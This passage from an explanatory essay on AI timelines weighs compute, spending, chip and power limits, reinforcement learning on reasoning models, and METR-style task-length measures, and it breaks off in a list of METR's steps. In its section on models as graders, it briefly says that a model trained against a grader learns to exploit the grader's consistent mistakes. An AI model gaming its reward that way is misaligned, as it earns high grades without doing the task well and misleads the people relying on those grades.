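Algorithmic progress also depends on compute, because researchers test new algorithms by running experiments on the same chips used for training. 80,000 Hours expects algorithmic progress to slow if compute growth does. A chip shortage would reduce both factors at once, so errors in estimates of effective compute growth are likely to compound.

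### The forecast against events

Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2027, but parts of it can already be checked. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared his claims with events up to May 2026 and found that most of the technology and infrastructure claims had come true or were on track, while most of the political ones were not. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that letting models think for much longer would greatly improve their abilities, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, about three months later. He also expected models to master GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, within a generation or two. The best score then was about 60%, and by May 2026, GPT-5 had scored 88% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94%.

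His record on raw compute is mixed. At half an OOM a year, a frontier model released in early 2025 should have used about nine times GPT-4's compute, which is close to the tenfold increase OpenAI aimed for with GPT-4.5. GPT-5 then fell below the trend because its training run was smaller.

Abilities have nonetheless kept rising, mostly because of changes that Aschenbrenner would call unhobbling. AGI Friday asks whether he would be vindicated if unhobbling produced the whole jump. He would be right about the pace, and he did warn readers against imagining only a bigger chatbot. But he gave a growth rate only for compute and algorithms, so if most of the gains come from unhobbling, his OOM count is little help in predicting how long they will last. He wrote that unhobblings "are likely finite".

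The main prediction, that AI will be able to do a researcher's job by 2027, is still unresolved. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have a system that could do the work of a research intern, which is well short of what was predicted.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Counts of effective compute measure what goes into a model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures what comes out, by combining many benchmarks into one score. The difficulty is that a benchmark is useful for only a few years, since early models all score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method that Epoch AI uses to connect them. They fitted

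score = σ(α × (C − D))

where

- C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty;
- α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability;
- σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The researchers anchored the scale to WinoGrande, a test of common sense, by setting its difficulty to zero and its α to one. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 implies a score of 83% on that test, and GPT-5's 2.65 implies 93%. The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that took different tests can still be compared through other models that took both tests.

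Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Ho and colleagues gave the formula no information about dates or compute, so they didn't build in the steady rise. The published index uses a different scale, which Epoch AI sets by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). On that scale, 0.55 units is roughly 13 to 16 points.

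Progress seems to have sped up in 2024. Epoch AI estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier pace. The faster pace had held as of September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra reached 167, 17 points above GPT-5's score thirteen months earlier.

The scores also allow a rough test of whether equal amounts of effective compute produce equal gains. GPT-4.5 was about two OOMs above GPT-4, one from compute and one from better algorithms, and it gained 0.49 units. OpenAI made o1 by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o, and o1 gained 0.51 units over GPT-4o without a larger pretraining run. Even o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scored slightly above GPT-4.5. Benchmarks with checkable answers probably favor reasoning models, but the difference is still large. An OOM of effective compute therefore doesn't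 produce a fixed gain in ability. The recent gains that took the least additional compute came from the category that Aschenbrenner couldn't count.

### From OOMs to jobs

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that one more jump would take AI from the level of a high-schooler to that of an expert researcher. Aschenbrenner remarks that AI has been developing at about three times the speed of a child, so four years of progress covered about twelve years of childhood. Another four years at that pace would bring it to the equivalent of about age thirty. But people between eighteen and thirty learn much of what they need on the job, which exams test poorly. Exams are also a large part of why GPT-4 counts as a high-schooler. They work fairly well for people, because someone who passes them usually has related skills. This may not hold for a model trained on huge amounts of exam-like text.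 Aschenbrenner admits that GPT-4 was uneven, but he attributes most of the gaps to hobbling.

Scaling laws don't show that equal increases in effective compute bring equal gains in ability. If each tenfold increase removes a third of the reducible loss, five remove about seven-eighths of it, and five more remove seven-eighths of what remains. The second five reduce the loss by the same proportion as the first five but by only about an eighth as much in absolute terms, and nobody knows which of the two matters for ability.

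The ECI has the same problem. Ho and colleagues point out that even people who know GPT-4 and GPT-5 well can't say what tasks a system could do after two more jumps as large as the one between them.

An automated researcher could arrive much later if it needs more than one jump. If it needs eight OOMs over GPT-4 instead of five and a half, the extra growth would take a little over two years at 12-fold a year, delaying its arrival until mid-2030. But 80,000 Hours thinks compute growth could fall to about 50% a year around 2029, because chip production can't expand fast enough. If compute growth slowed that much after spring 2028 while efficiency kept tripling each year, the system would arrive in early 2032. If efficiency growth also fell to 50% a year, it would arrive in 2035.

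## Investment, chips and researchers

How long effective compute can keep growing twelvefold a year depends on how many chips companies can buy, house and power. More chips allow larger training runs and more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. 80,000 Hours attributes the fourfold yearly growth in training compute to 2.5 times as much spending, chips that run 1.3 times as fast, and another factor of 1.3 from adapting those chips to AI work. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for nearly two-thirds of the growth.

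### Capital spending

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Excluding Oracle, their capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as servers and buildings, was $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025 (Quartz, 2026). Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 84% more than a year earlier. The table gives his figures, except that Microsoft's quarterly figure comes from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report.

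| | Third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | about $210 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

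These totals include some spending that has little to do with AI. For instance, only about $51 billion of Amazon's spending that quarter went to its cloud business.

In their third-quarter results, the companies gave no figures for 2027 spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet's finance chief said its spending would increase significantly. The investment bank Jefferies put the average analyst forecast for the four at $1.04 trillion, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). That would be a record, but growth would slow to about 42%, after 84% in 2025 and a rise of about 77% that spending is on course for in 2026. Growth rates matter more than dollar totals for arguments that count orders of magnitude. An S&P Global forecast for technology infrastructure, which may cover a different set of companies, rises 52%, from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2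 trillion in 2027, according to Gerut's *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026).

The companies are also running out of spare cash. Over the twelve months to September 2026, the four had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and in the third quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more than they took in. Further growth in spending will therefore depend more on borrowing, selling shares or AI revenue. Jefferies noted that lenders had begun to charge more for the risk, and its columnist Christopher Wood thought spending might peak in 2026, or at least pause. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) describes a November survey by Bank of America in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

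A sudden collapse still looks unlikely, because much of the money is already committed. Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* adds up about $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases at the same four companies and Oracle. But some of the leases run for thirty years, and some of the purchases are for other things, such as content licences. These commitments might keep spending high in 2027 and 2028 without sustaining growth of 80% a year.

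### Chips and clusters

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in Nvidia H100s, a chip released in 2022. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated in January 2026 that the chips sold so far had a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity then grew 2.6-fold in a year. The new capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

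Total AI computing power is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Training compute for the largest models has grown faster, at about fourfold a year, because companies have been giving a rising share of their chips to training, which can't continue indefinitely. Once the share stops rising, training compute can grow only as fast as the total. With algorithms still improving threefold a year, effective compute would then grow 7.5-fold a year instead of 12-fold, even if chip factories kept up with demand.

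The largest individual sites have also grown faster than total computing capacity. In late November 2026, the largest was the AI company SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI puts it at 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts, ahead of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 1 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

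An H100 does about 10^15 calculations a second, and a training run might achieve a third of that. At that rate, the whole of Colossus 2 could do roughly 5 × 10^27 calculations in four months, about 250 times as many as GPT-4's training run used. At the recent pace, capacity would double twice more by early 2028, which would be enough for the run of 2 × 10^28 calculations that 80,000 Hours projects for that year. The hardware is therefore roughly on schedule, although a company would have to devote an entire site to one model.

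Paying for larger sites may be harder. In October, Epoch AI estimated the cost of the Abilene site, which was smaller then, at $23.4 billion for 764,000 H100-equivalents, or about $31,000 each. At that price, a site four times the size of Colossus 2 would cost about $180 billion, not far below Amazon's entire capital budget for 2026. Computing power gets cheaper every year, so the actual cost would be lower, but one company can't keep doubling its largest site every seven months for many more years.

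### Researchers

Workforce figures are older and rougher than those for investment and chips. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025, which means it doubled roughly every fifteen months. Anthropic and Google DeepMind more than tripled over the same period, and new companies entered the field. The number of machine-learning papers was doubling about every two years, according to a 2022 study.

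None of these figures is a count of the people who improve models, since staff totals include salespeople and lawyers, and most papers have no effect on leading systems. The figures do show that the number of people working on AI has been multiplying, which can't last as long as growth in chips might. If OpenAI's staff kept doubling every fifteen months, it would have 48,000 employees by March 2030 and 768,000 by March 2035.

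### Why the next few years might count for more

Aschenbrenner spread his uncertainty over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of over years, so he considered AGI most likely to arrive in the years when effective compute grows fastest. 80,000 Hours agrees, and counts growth in the research workforce as well as in compute.

This example applies his method, with invented inputs, to a slowdown that comes in stages. Suppose transformative AI needs between 0 and 12 more OOMs of effective compute than the best systems have at the start of 2027, with every point in that range equally likely. The chance that it arrives in a given year is then the number of OOMs developers cross that year, divided by 12. Suppose also that effective compute grows twelvefold a year, or 1.08 OOMs, through 2029. Compute growth then falls to 50% a year, while algorithms keep improving threefold a year for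 two more years before also slowing to 50%.

| Years | Growth in effective compute | OOMs per year | Chance in each year | Total chance by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 12-fold a year | 1.08 | 9.0% | 27% |
| 2030–2031 | 4.5-fold a year | 0.65 | 5.4% | 38% |
| 2032–2036 | 2.25-fold a year | 0.35 | 2.9% | 53% |

Each year at the fast rate therefore has about three times the chance of a year at the slow rate. At the slow rate, developers would cross the last of the 12 orders of magnitude in 2053.

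The three-to-one ratio would be the same for any range wide enough to cover the whole period, because it depends only on the growth rates. The 9% depends on the choice of 12 OOMs. With a range of 30 OOMs, each fast year would have a chance of only 3.6%, and the total by the end of 2036 would be 21%. The argument can support the claim that 2028 is likelier than 2034, but we would need some other reason to think that either year is likely.

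The table gives each year's chance as estimated at the start of 2027. If transformative AI had not arrived by 2032, a forecaster would know that the first 4.5 OOMs had not been enough, and would put the chance for that year at 4.7% instead of 2.9%. Slow growth therefore lowers the odds by less than the table seems to imply, because each year without transformative AI rules out part of the range of OOMs that might be needed.

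### Whether more money buys proportionate progress

On the available measures, AI progress has not sped up as spending has grown. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a steady rate since 2024, while the four companies' capital spending has grown by about 80% a year. Each equal gain has therefore taken a much larger budget than the one before. This is compatible with the case for short timelines, which depends only on steady progress while inputs keep multiplying. But it implies that progress will slow once spending stops growing, even if spending stays high.

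Steady progress in research also requires an exponentially growing workforce because, as 80,000 Hours points out, each discovery makes the next one harder. OpenAI's staff growth allows a crude estimate of the effect. If the research workforce doubled every fifteen months while algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then efficiency doubled about twice for each doubling of the workforce. If the workforce then doubled only every three years, the same relation would mean that efficiency doubled every eighteen months, or grew about 1.6-fold a year. This is probably too optimistic, since researchers also had far more chips to experiment on each year, which presumably explains some of the past gains.

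80,000 Hours expects the talent pool to last until the end of the decade and growth to slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can substitute for researchers by then. It estimates that progress which used to take two years would take three to five if only compute growth slows, and five to seven if workforce growth slows too.

### The supply limits

The slowdown in compute growth after 2029 results mainly from limits on chip production. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures all the leading AI chips. Until recently it used most of its advanced production lines for mobile phone chips, so AI companies could get more chips by taking over a larger share of existing lines. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI already uses about half of them. After one more doubling AI would use them all, and supply could grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories.

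Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced ones. 80,000 Hours thinks that even if ASML makes as many machines as it can, world chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by about 56% a year, which 80,000 Hours rounds to 50%. The 20% figure is uncertain because it rests on remarks that Dylan Patel, who runs a semiconductor research firm, made in an interview, although the AI Futures Project's forecast is similar.

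Power is the other constraint. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks can draw 20.4 gigawatts including cooling, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. 80,000 Hours expects AI chips to use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take 40% or more. Microsoft has already cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that shortages of advanced chips and data-centre power have persisted across the industry.

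The best reply to concerns about chip and power limits is that nobody has yet spent seriously on removing them. TSMC has put about $150 billion into new capacity over five years, less than its four largest data-centre customers spent in the third quarter of 2026. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it. If AI earned trillions of dollars, some of that money would go to factories and power stations. I find this convincing for power, where developers can choose among several kinds of plant, but less so for lithography, where a single company would have to expand a very complicated supply chain several years before the demand arrives.

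### Soon, or much later

On balance, the supply limits are evidence for longer timelines, because they lower the probability of AGI arriving in the 2030s without raising it for the 2020s. In the illustration, the chance by the end of 2029 is 27% whether or not growth slows afterwards, but the chance by the end of 2036 is 53% with a slowdown and 90% without one. People sometimes summarise all this as "AGI by 2030 or a long wait", which makes the coming slowdown sound like a reason to expect AI soon.

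If investors balked and the fast growth lasted only through 2027, with the two slower stages following as before, the total by 2036 would be lower still, at about 40%.

The starting point of the range matters even more. Two forecasters could agree on every figure for chips, money and staff and still give very different odds. One who thinks transformative AI needs at least 6 more OOMs would see no chance of it by the end of 2029, because developers cross only about 3.2 OOMs by then, and would not expect it before 2036. One who thinks it needs at most 4 more would put the chance by the end of 2029 at about 80%.

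In the illustration, about a quarter of the probability falls between 2030 and 2036. 80,000 Hours very roughly gives 40% to transformative effects within the next few years, 30% to a medium path that reaches them before 2036, and 30% to everything else. It says each estimate could easily move by 25 percentage points.

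## Reinforcement learning and reasoning models

GPT-5 relied on a cheaper method, reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers. People who expect transformative AI soon see this as a second way to turn compute into ability, in addition to larger pretraining runs. How much it helps their case depends on how fast the returns shrink and on whether practice at mathematics and coding makes a model better at work that can't be checked quickly.

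### The training loop

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with about 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Their training run was far smaller than commercial ones but followed the usual steps.

1. The training program picks 512 problems with known answers.
2. The model makes 16 attempts at each one. An attempt is a chain of thought that ends in an answer. The model picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
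3. The program compares each answer with the known one and gives a reward, typically 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
4. It subtracts the average reward for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely, and the tokens in the others less likely.

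The researchers ran this loop 200 times, so the model learned from about 1.6 million graded attempts.

If all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. So RL works only on problems the model already solves some of the time. 80,000 Hours says the method didn't seem to work before 2023 because models made so many mistakes at each step that a long chain of reasoning rarely reached a right answer, which left little to reward.

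### o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 scored 77.3% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, against 50.6% for GPT-4o. o1 also outscored the experts with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited for comparison. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 averaged 74%, against 12% for GPT-4o.

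Three months later, OpenAI announced o3, which improved further in mathematics, science and coding. In *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025), Epoch AI inferred from a chart in the launch video that training o3 used ten times as much RL compute as training o1.

OpenAI disclosed little about its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers first built R1-Zero, which reasoned well but produced output that was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, they started with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and then applied RL. They kept the good outputs as further training examples and finished with more RL aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond against 75.7% for a later version of o1, according to *Reasoning Models*, a set of study notes.

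R1's RL was cheap. Epoch AI estimated that it cost about $1 million, around 20% of the cost of pretraining the underlying model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) cites a lower figure from DeepSeek of 100,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. That would be about $200,000 at the $2 an hour that Epoch AI treats as typical. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic was optimistic about the low cost, writing that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains" and that companies were rushing to spend hundreds of millions or billions.

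### Distillation

Long chains of thought take a lot of computation, and distillation can transfer some of their benefit to a faster model. Engineers have a reasoning model solve many problems at length, discard the attempts with wrong answers, and train another model to reproduce the rest. The new model can often reach the same answers with less thinking. 80,000 Hours suggests that developers could repeat the cycle by letting the new model think for longer, collecting its better answers, and training a third model on them. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go within days by essentially this process, without training on human games.

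However, the cycle depends on a way to check results, such as the rules of Go, which determine who won. Without one, each model would copy its predecessor's mistakes along with its good answers.

Distillation also makes RL appear to need less compute than it does. RL for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01% as much compute as pretraining, and RL for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1%, yet both models scored impressively. Both had first been trained on reasoning written by other companies' models, so Epoch AI doubts that much can be inferred from them about the compute needed to advance the frontier.

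Training on another model's solutions can also make a model worse. Cheng and colleagues trained models on 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model. Qwen3-14B, from the same family as the larger model, then got worse in many areas. Gemma 3, a Google model of similar size, declined more, getting worse on every kind of task outside mathematics.

### Thinking for longer

Reasoning models also made it worthwhile to use more compute on each question. When OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy on AIME against thinking time on a logarithmic scale, the points lay close to a straight line. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimates from this chart that accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% with a hundredfold increase in thinking time, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. He found a similar slope for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME and for several OpenAI models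 on a set of visual puzzles. But he notes that accuracy on some tests levels off below 80%, and the straight section is presumably the middle of an S-shaped curve.

A developer can also use the compute for many separate attempts. o1's AIME score rose from 74% with one attempt to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. On GPQA Diamond, the same voting method raised the score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. Voting can correct mistakes that vary between attempts, but not a mistake the model keeps making.

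Unlike training, thinking time costs money every time someone uses the model. Ord calculates that o1's gains came mostly from chains of thought about 30 times longer, which makes each answer about 30 times as expensive. The expense matters less for a few very valuable problems. 80,000 Hours estimates that a customer could pay 100,000 times the usual price to get abilities that would otherwise arrive two years later. A forecast should therefore distinguish when AI can first do something from when it can do it cheaply.

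### The second axis of scaling

The argument for short timelines is that RL and thinking time multiply the gains from pretraining. A larger pretraining run produces a model that solves more problems by chance, which gives RL more successes to reward. RL then makes long chains of thought reliable enough to be worth paying for. Developers can increase pretraining, RL and thinking time at once, so a slowdown in one need not slow overall progress.

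Khatri and colleagues found some support for this when they applied the same RL recipe to a model with 8 billion parameters and to a much larger one. The larger model passed the smaller one's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute. An April 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four measures of AI ability.

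The gains from RL and from longer thinking overlap. RL helped o1 in large part by making longer thinking useful, so a forecaster who credits RL with all of o1's improvement and then adds the benefit of thinking time counts part of that improvement twice.

### What extra RL compute buys

Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours looking for an RL counterpart to the pretraining scaling laws. They fitted

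R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where

- R(C) is the share of problems that the model solves after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is its starting level;
- A is the ceiling that it approaches with unlimited RL compute;
- C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain;
- B sets how steeply performance rises.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the results at 100,000. This is a good sign for forecasting, although the results were measured on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems.

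The formula also implies that the gains run out quickly. B was about 2 for the best recipe, so the model went from 10% to 90% of its total gain with nine times the compute. This applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. To keep improving, developers must raise the ceiling. In the experiments, several changes did this, including a larger model and longer chains of thought. In one setting, a fix to the numerical precision of the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Developers also need new problems that are varied, difficult and checkable, and Epoch AI worries that these will be harder to find. Distillation can supply more solutions but not new problems.

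Ord's estimate of the returns covers a longer stretch and is much less encouraging. In OpenAI's charts for o1, accuracy rose half as steeply with RL compute as with thinking time. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised AIME accuracy from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. A chart from the o3 launch similarly shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude.

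He then converts the result into GPT generations, each a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. According to published estimates, one generation improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more thinking time. RL compute has to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking time for the same gain, so a GPT-sized jump from RL alone would take about a million times the RL compute.

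Ord's estimate that a GPT-sized jump would need a million times the compute is rough. It combines two approximate conversions, and the o1 charts had no numbers on their compute axes. The evidence on RL also comes mostly from one mathematics competition, and better training methods would reduce the compute needed. Even if the estimate is 100 times too high, though, the jump would still need 10,000 times the compute.

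Later work hasn't settled the shape of the curve. Cheng and colleagues compared Khatri's S-shaped formula with the straight line on a logarithmic scale that Meta had reported for its Muse Spark model. Over the first 200 training steps, the two fitted about equally well. When the researchers extended training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, their mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, but a run that included 5,000 coding problems bent towards a plateau. Forecasts for mathematics were reliable in both runs, but those for coding and planning were much less so. A company that has seen steady gains from RL can't tell from the curve alone whether they are about to flatten.

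### Why RL compute can no longer grow tenfold in a few months

Early increases in RL added little to total training compute because RL was such a small part of it. If pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and RL uses 0.01, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 units to 1.1, or about 9%. Once RL also uses 1 unit, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, which is 5.5 times as much. After that, each tenfold increase in RL requires nearly ten times as much total compute.

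In May 2025, Epoch AI predicted that RL compute might catch up with the largest training runs within a year, and that its growth would then slow to the general rate of about fourfold a year. Ord concluded from a chart in xAI's launch video that Grok 4, in July 2025, used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. 80,000 Hours now reports that RL takes up most of training compute and expects RL compute to grow only as fast as total training compute.

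If RL compute grows fourfold a year, each tenfold increase takes about twenty months, whereas the one from o1 to o3 took a few months. On Ord's figures, going from 20% to 80% on a test like AIME would take between six and seven years, and an improvement as large as one between GPT generations would take ten. Growth in RL compute alone is therefore weak support for forecasting transformative AI by 2030.

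*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) goes further and uses Ord's figures to put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. It says users might not even notice the gain from another millionfold increase, whereas Ord equates that gain with a whole GPT generation. The essay also assumes that little else will improve.

Progress has continued since RL became expensive. The Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising at the same pace, and 80,000 Hours' August 2025 forecast for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was several years too slow. Better training environments, longer thinking and larger pretraining runs probably compensated for the higher cost of RL. This shows that forecasters can't predict overall progress from extra RL compute alone, though it doesn't refute Ord's calculation about that compute.

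### Beyond checkable problems

A program can check a mathematical answer or run tests on a piece of code in seconds, at almost no cost. It can't check a legal strategy, a business plan or a research direction that way, because the results may take years and people may disagree about whether they were good. Cheng and colleagues needed 1.6 million graded attempts to improve one small model at mathematics. A company that tests a business plan on real customers might get a few results a year.

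The short-timelines argument applies to work that is hard to check only if skills learned on checkable problems carry over to it, or if developers find another source of rewards.

In OpenAI's tests, o1's gains carried over unevenly to different subjects. o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, so the gains reached well beyond mathematics. But on GPQA Diamond, scores rose from 59.5% with GPT-4o to 92.8% with o1 in physics, and only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology, perhaps because physics questions involve more calculation. Human judges comparing anonymous answers to open-ended requests strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for coding, data analysis and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. 80,000 Hours also mentions a report that o1 improved at legal reasoning without apparent training in it, but the source is a podcast.

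In controlled experiments, Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 the same mathematics training. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other declined. Adding coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding, but not everything else.

To see how the training had changed the model's approach, the researchers then compared 16 of Qwen's answers to each of 240 questions before RL with 16 afterwards. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding problem, for example, the model used three methods before RL and only binary search afterwards. About 13% of the trained model's answers followed a strategy absent from the earlier 16, although a sample that small could easily miss a method the model had always used occasionally.

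Their explanation is that RL mostly makes a model favour strategies that worked in training. This helps on a new task that rewards the same strategies and hurts on one that needs a strategy the training has suppressed. It also accounts for their finding that RL usually raised the share of mathematics problems a model solved in one attempt, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that Qwen had rarely solved, the first share rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and the second from 34% to 51%.

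If they are right, transfer to hard-to-check work depends on how much that work resembles the training problems. Careful step-by-step deduction and checking for one's own errors probably help almost anywhere, while a habit of searching for a single correct answer might not help with a negotiation. The experiments can't measure this well. They used small models and short training runs, and most of their tests have definite answers, so they mainly measure transfer between checkable tasks.

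Thane Ruthenis, in *A Bear Case* (2025), predicted that RL would not generalise meaningfully beyond areas where results are easy to check. Since then, the largest gains have come in mathematics and coding, where both he and the optimists expected RL to work best.

### Models as graders

When no program can check an answer, another model can grade it. 80,000 Hours argues that this could extend RL to strategy and writing, because judging a strategy is easier than devising one. Each generation of models could then provide better graders for the next.

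OpenAI has shown that a learned scoring function can help on problems with right answers. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, a version of o1 wrote many candidate programs for each problem and could submit 50. It scored 213 points when OpenAI chose the submissions using test cases and the scoring function, against an average of 156 for random choices. On AIME, using a scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts gave 93%, against 83% for a vote among 64. The model often produced a right answer but couldn't reliably identify it on its own.

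But OpenAI could compare that grader's choices with known answers. A grader of business plans has to learn from people's opinions, which conflict and are sometimes wrong. The model it trains will learn to do whatever earns a high grade, including exploiting the grader's consistent mistakes, and at some point more training will only make the model better at exploiting them. Ruthenis expected AI feedback to bring a one-off improvement for each domain. A better grader would raise that limit, so 80,000 Hours' cycle could continue if graders improved along with the models. 80,000 Hours argues that this could happen but gives no experimental evidence for it.

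The best evidence it cites from a field where work is hard to check is a March 2026 test by the *New York Times*, in which most people preferred AI writing to passages by famous novelists such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin. Developers can collect readers' preferences quickly and in large numbers, which makes them well suited to training a grader. Those preferences are less useful for judging a business plan, which can impress every reader and still lose money.

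## Tools, scaffolding and the length of tasks AI can finish

A model that could judge a business plan would still need the company's accounts, a way to look up competitors' prices, and notes that last from one day to the next. Scaffolding, the software around a model, supplies these. Engineers can improve it without further training, so people who expect transformative AI soon count it as another source of progress. Scaffolding also lets AI attempt tasks that would take a person days, and the length of the tasks AI can finish has become one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress.

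### Ability that better software could release

An agent starts by writing a plan for the user's goal. After each action, such as running a program or opening a web page, the scaffolding adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the model revises its plan. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffolding for a long task also has to store earlier results and retrieve the relevant ones.

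80,000 Hours compares GPT-4 to a clever new colleague who answers a question or two on the first day and then leaves the company. Such a colleague would be of little use without a login, the project's history or time to check the work. According to the overhang argument, many current models are in this position, with abilities they could use if they had better tools, longer memory and access to a workplace's files. If so, AI would keep getting more useful for a while even if training stopped, and forecasts based only on training compute put transformative AI too late. But better software can only bring out abilities a model already has, and nobody knows in advance how extensive those are.

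*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic attempt to measure the gains from techniques such as tool use, better prompts and choosing the best of several answers. It estimated how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement. Most of the techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that is about one to two years of progress. The researchers ran no experiments of their own, though, and each estimate applies only to the benchmark on which the technique had been tested. Developers have since built many of these techniques into their models, so forecasters can't count those gains again.

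In everyday use, it is hard to separate the effects of better scaffolding from those of better models. 80,000 Hours cites the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who thought in October 2025 that useful agents were a decade away and wrote two months later that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". In those months, companies improved their coding agents and also released new models, including Claude Opus 4.5.

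### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizons measure a model and its scaffolding together. Marcus and Davis, who criticise the method, describe one task in which a programmer must match incoming payments across currencies and time zones without processing any twice. METR recorded that this took a person 23 hours and 37 minutes. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), combined two existing collections of tasks with 66 short new ones, some of which take a person about a second.

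METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the steps.

1. METR hires skilled people to attempt each task, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. They have about five years' experience on average.
2. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people take one, two and four hours, the length is two hours. For some tasks, METR has to use an expert's estimate instead.
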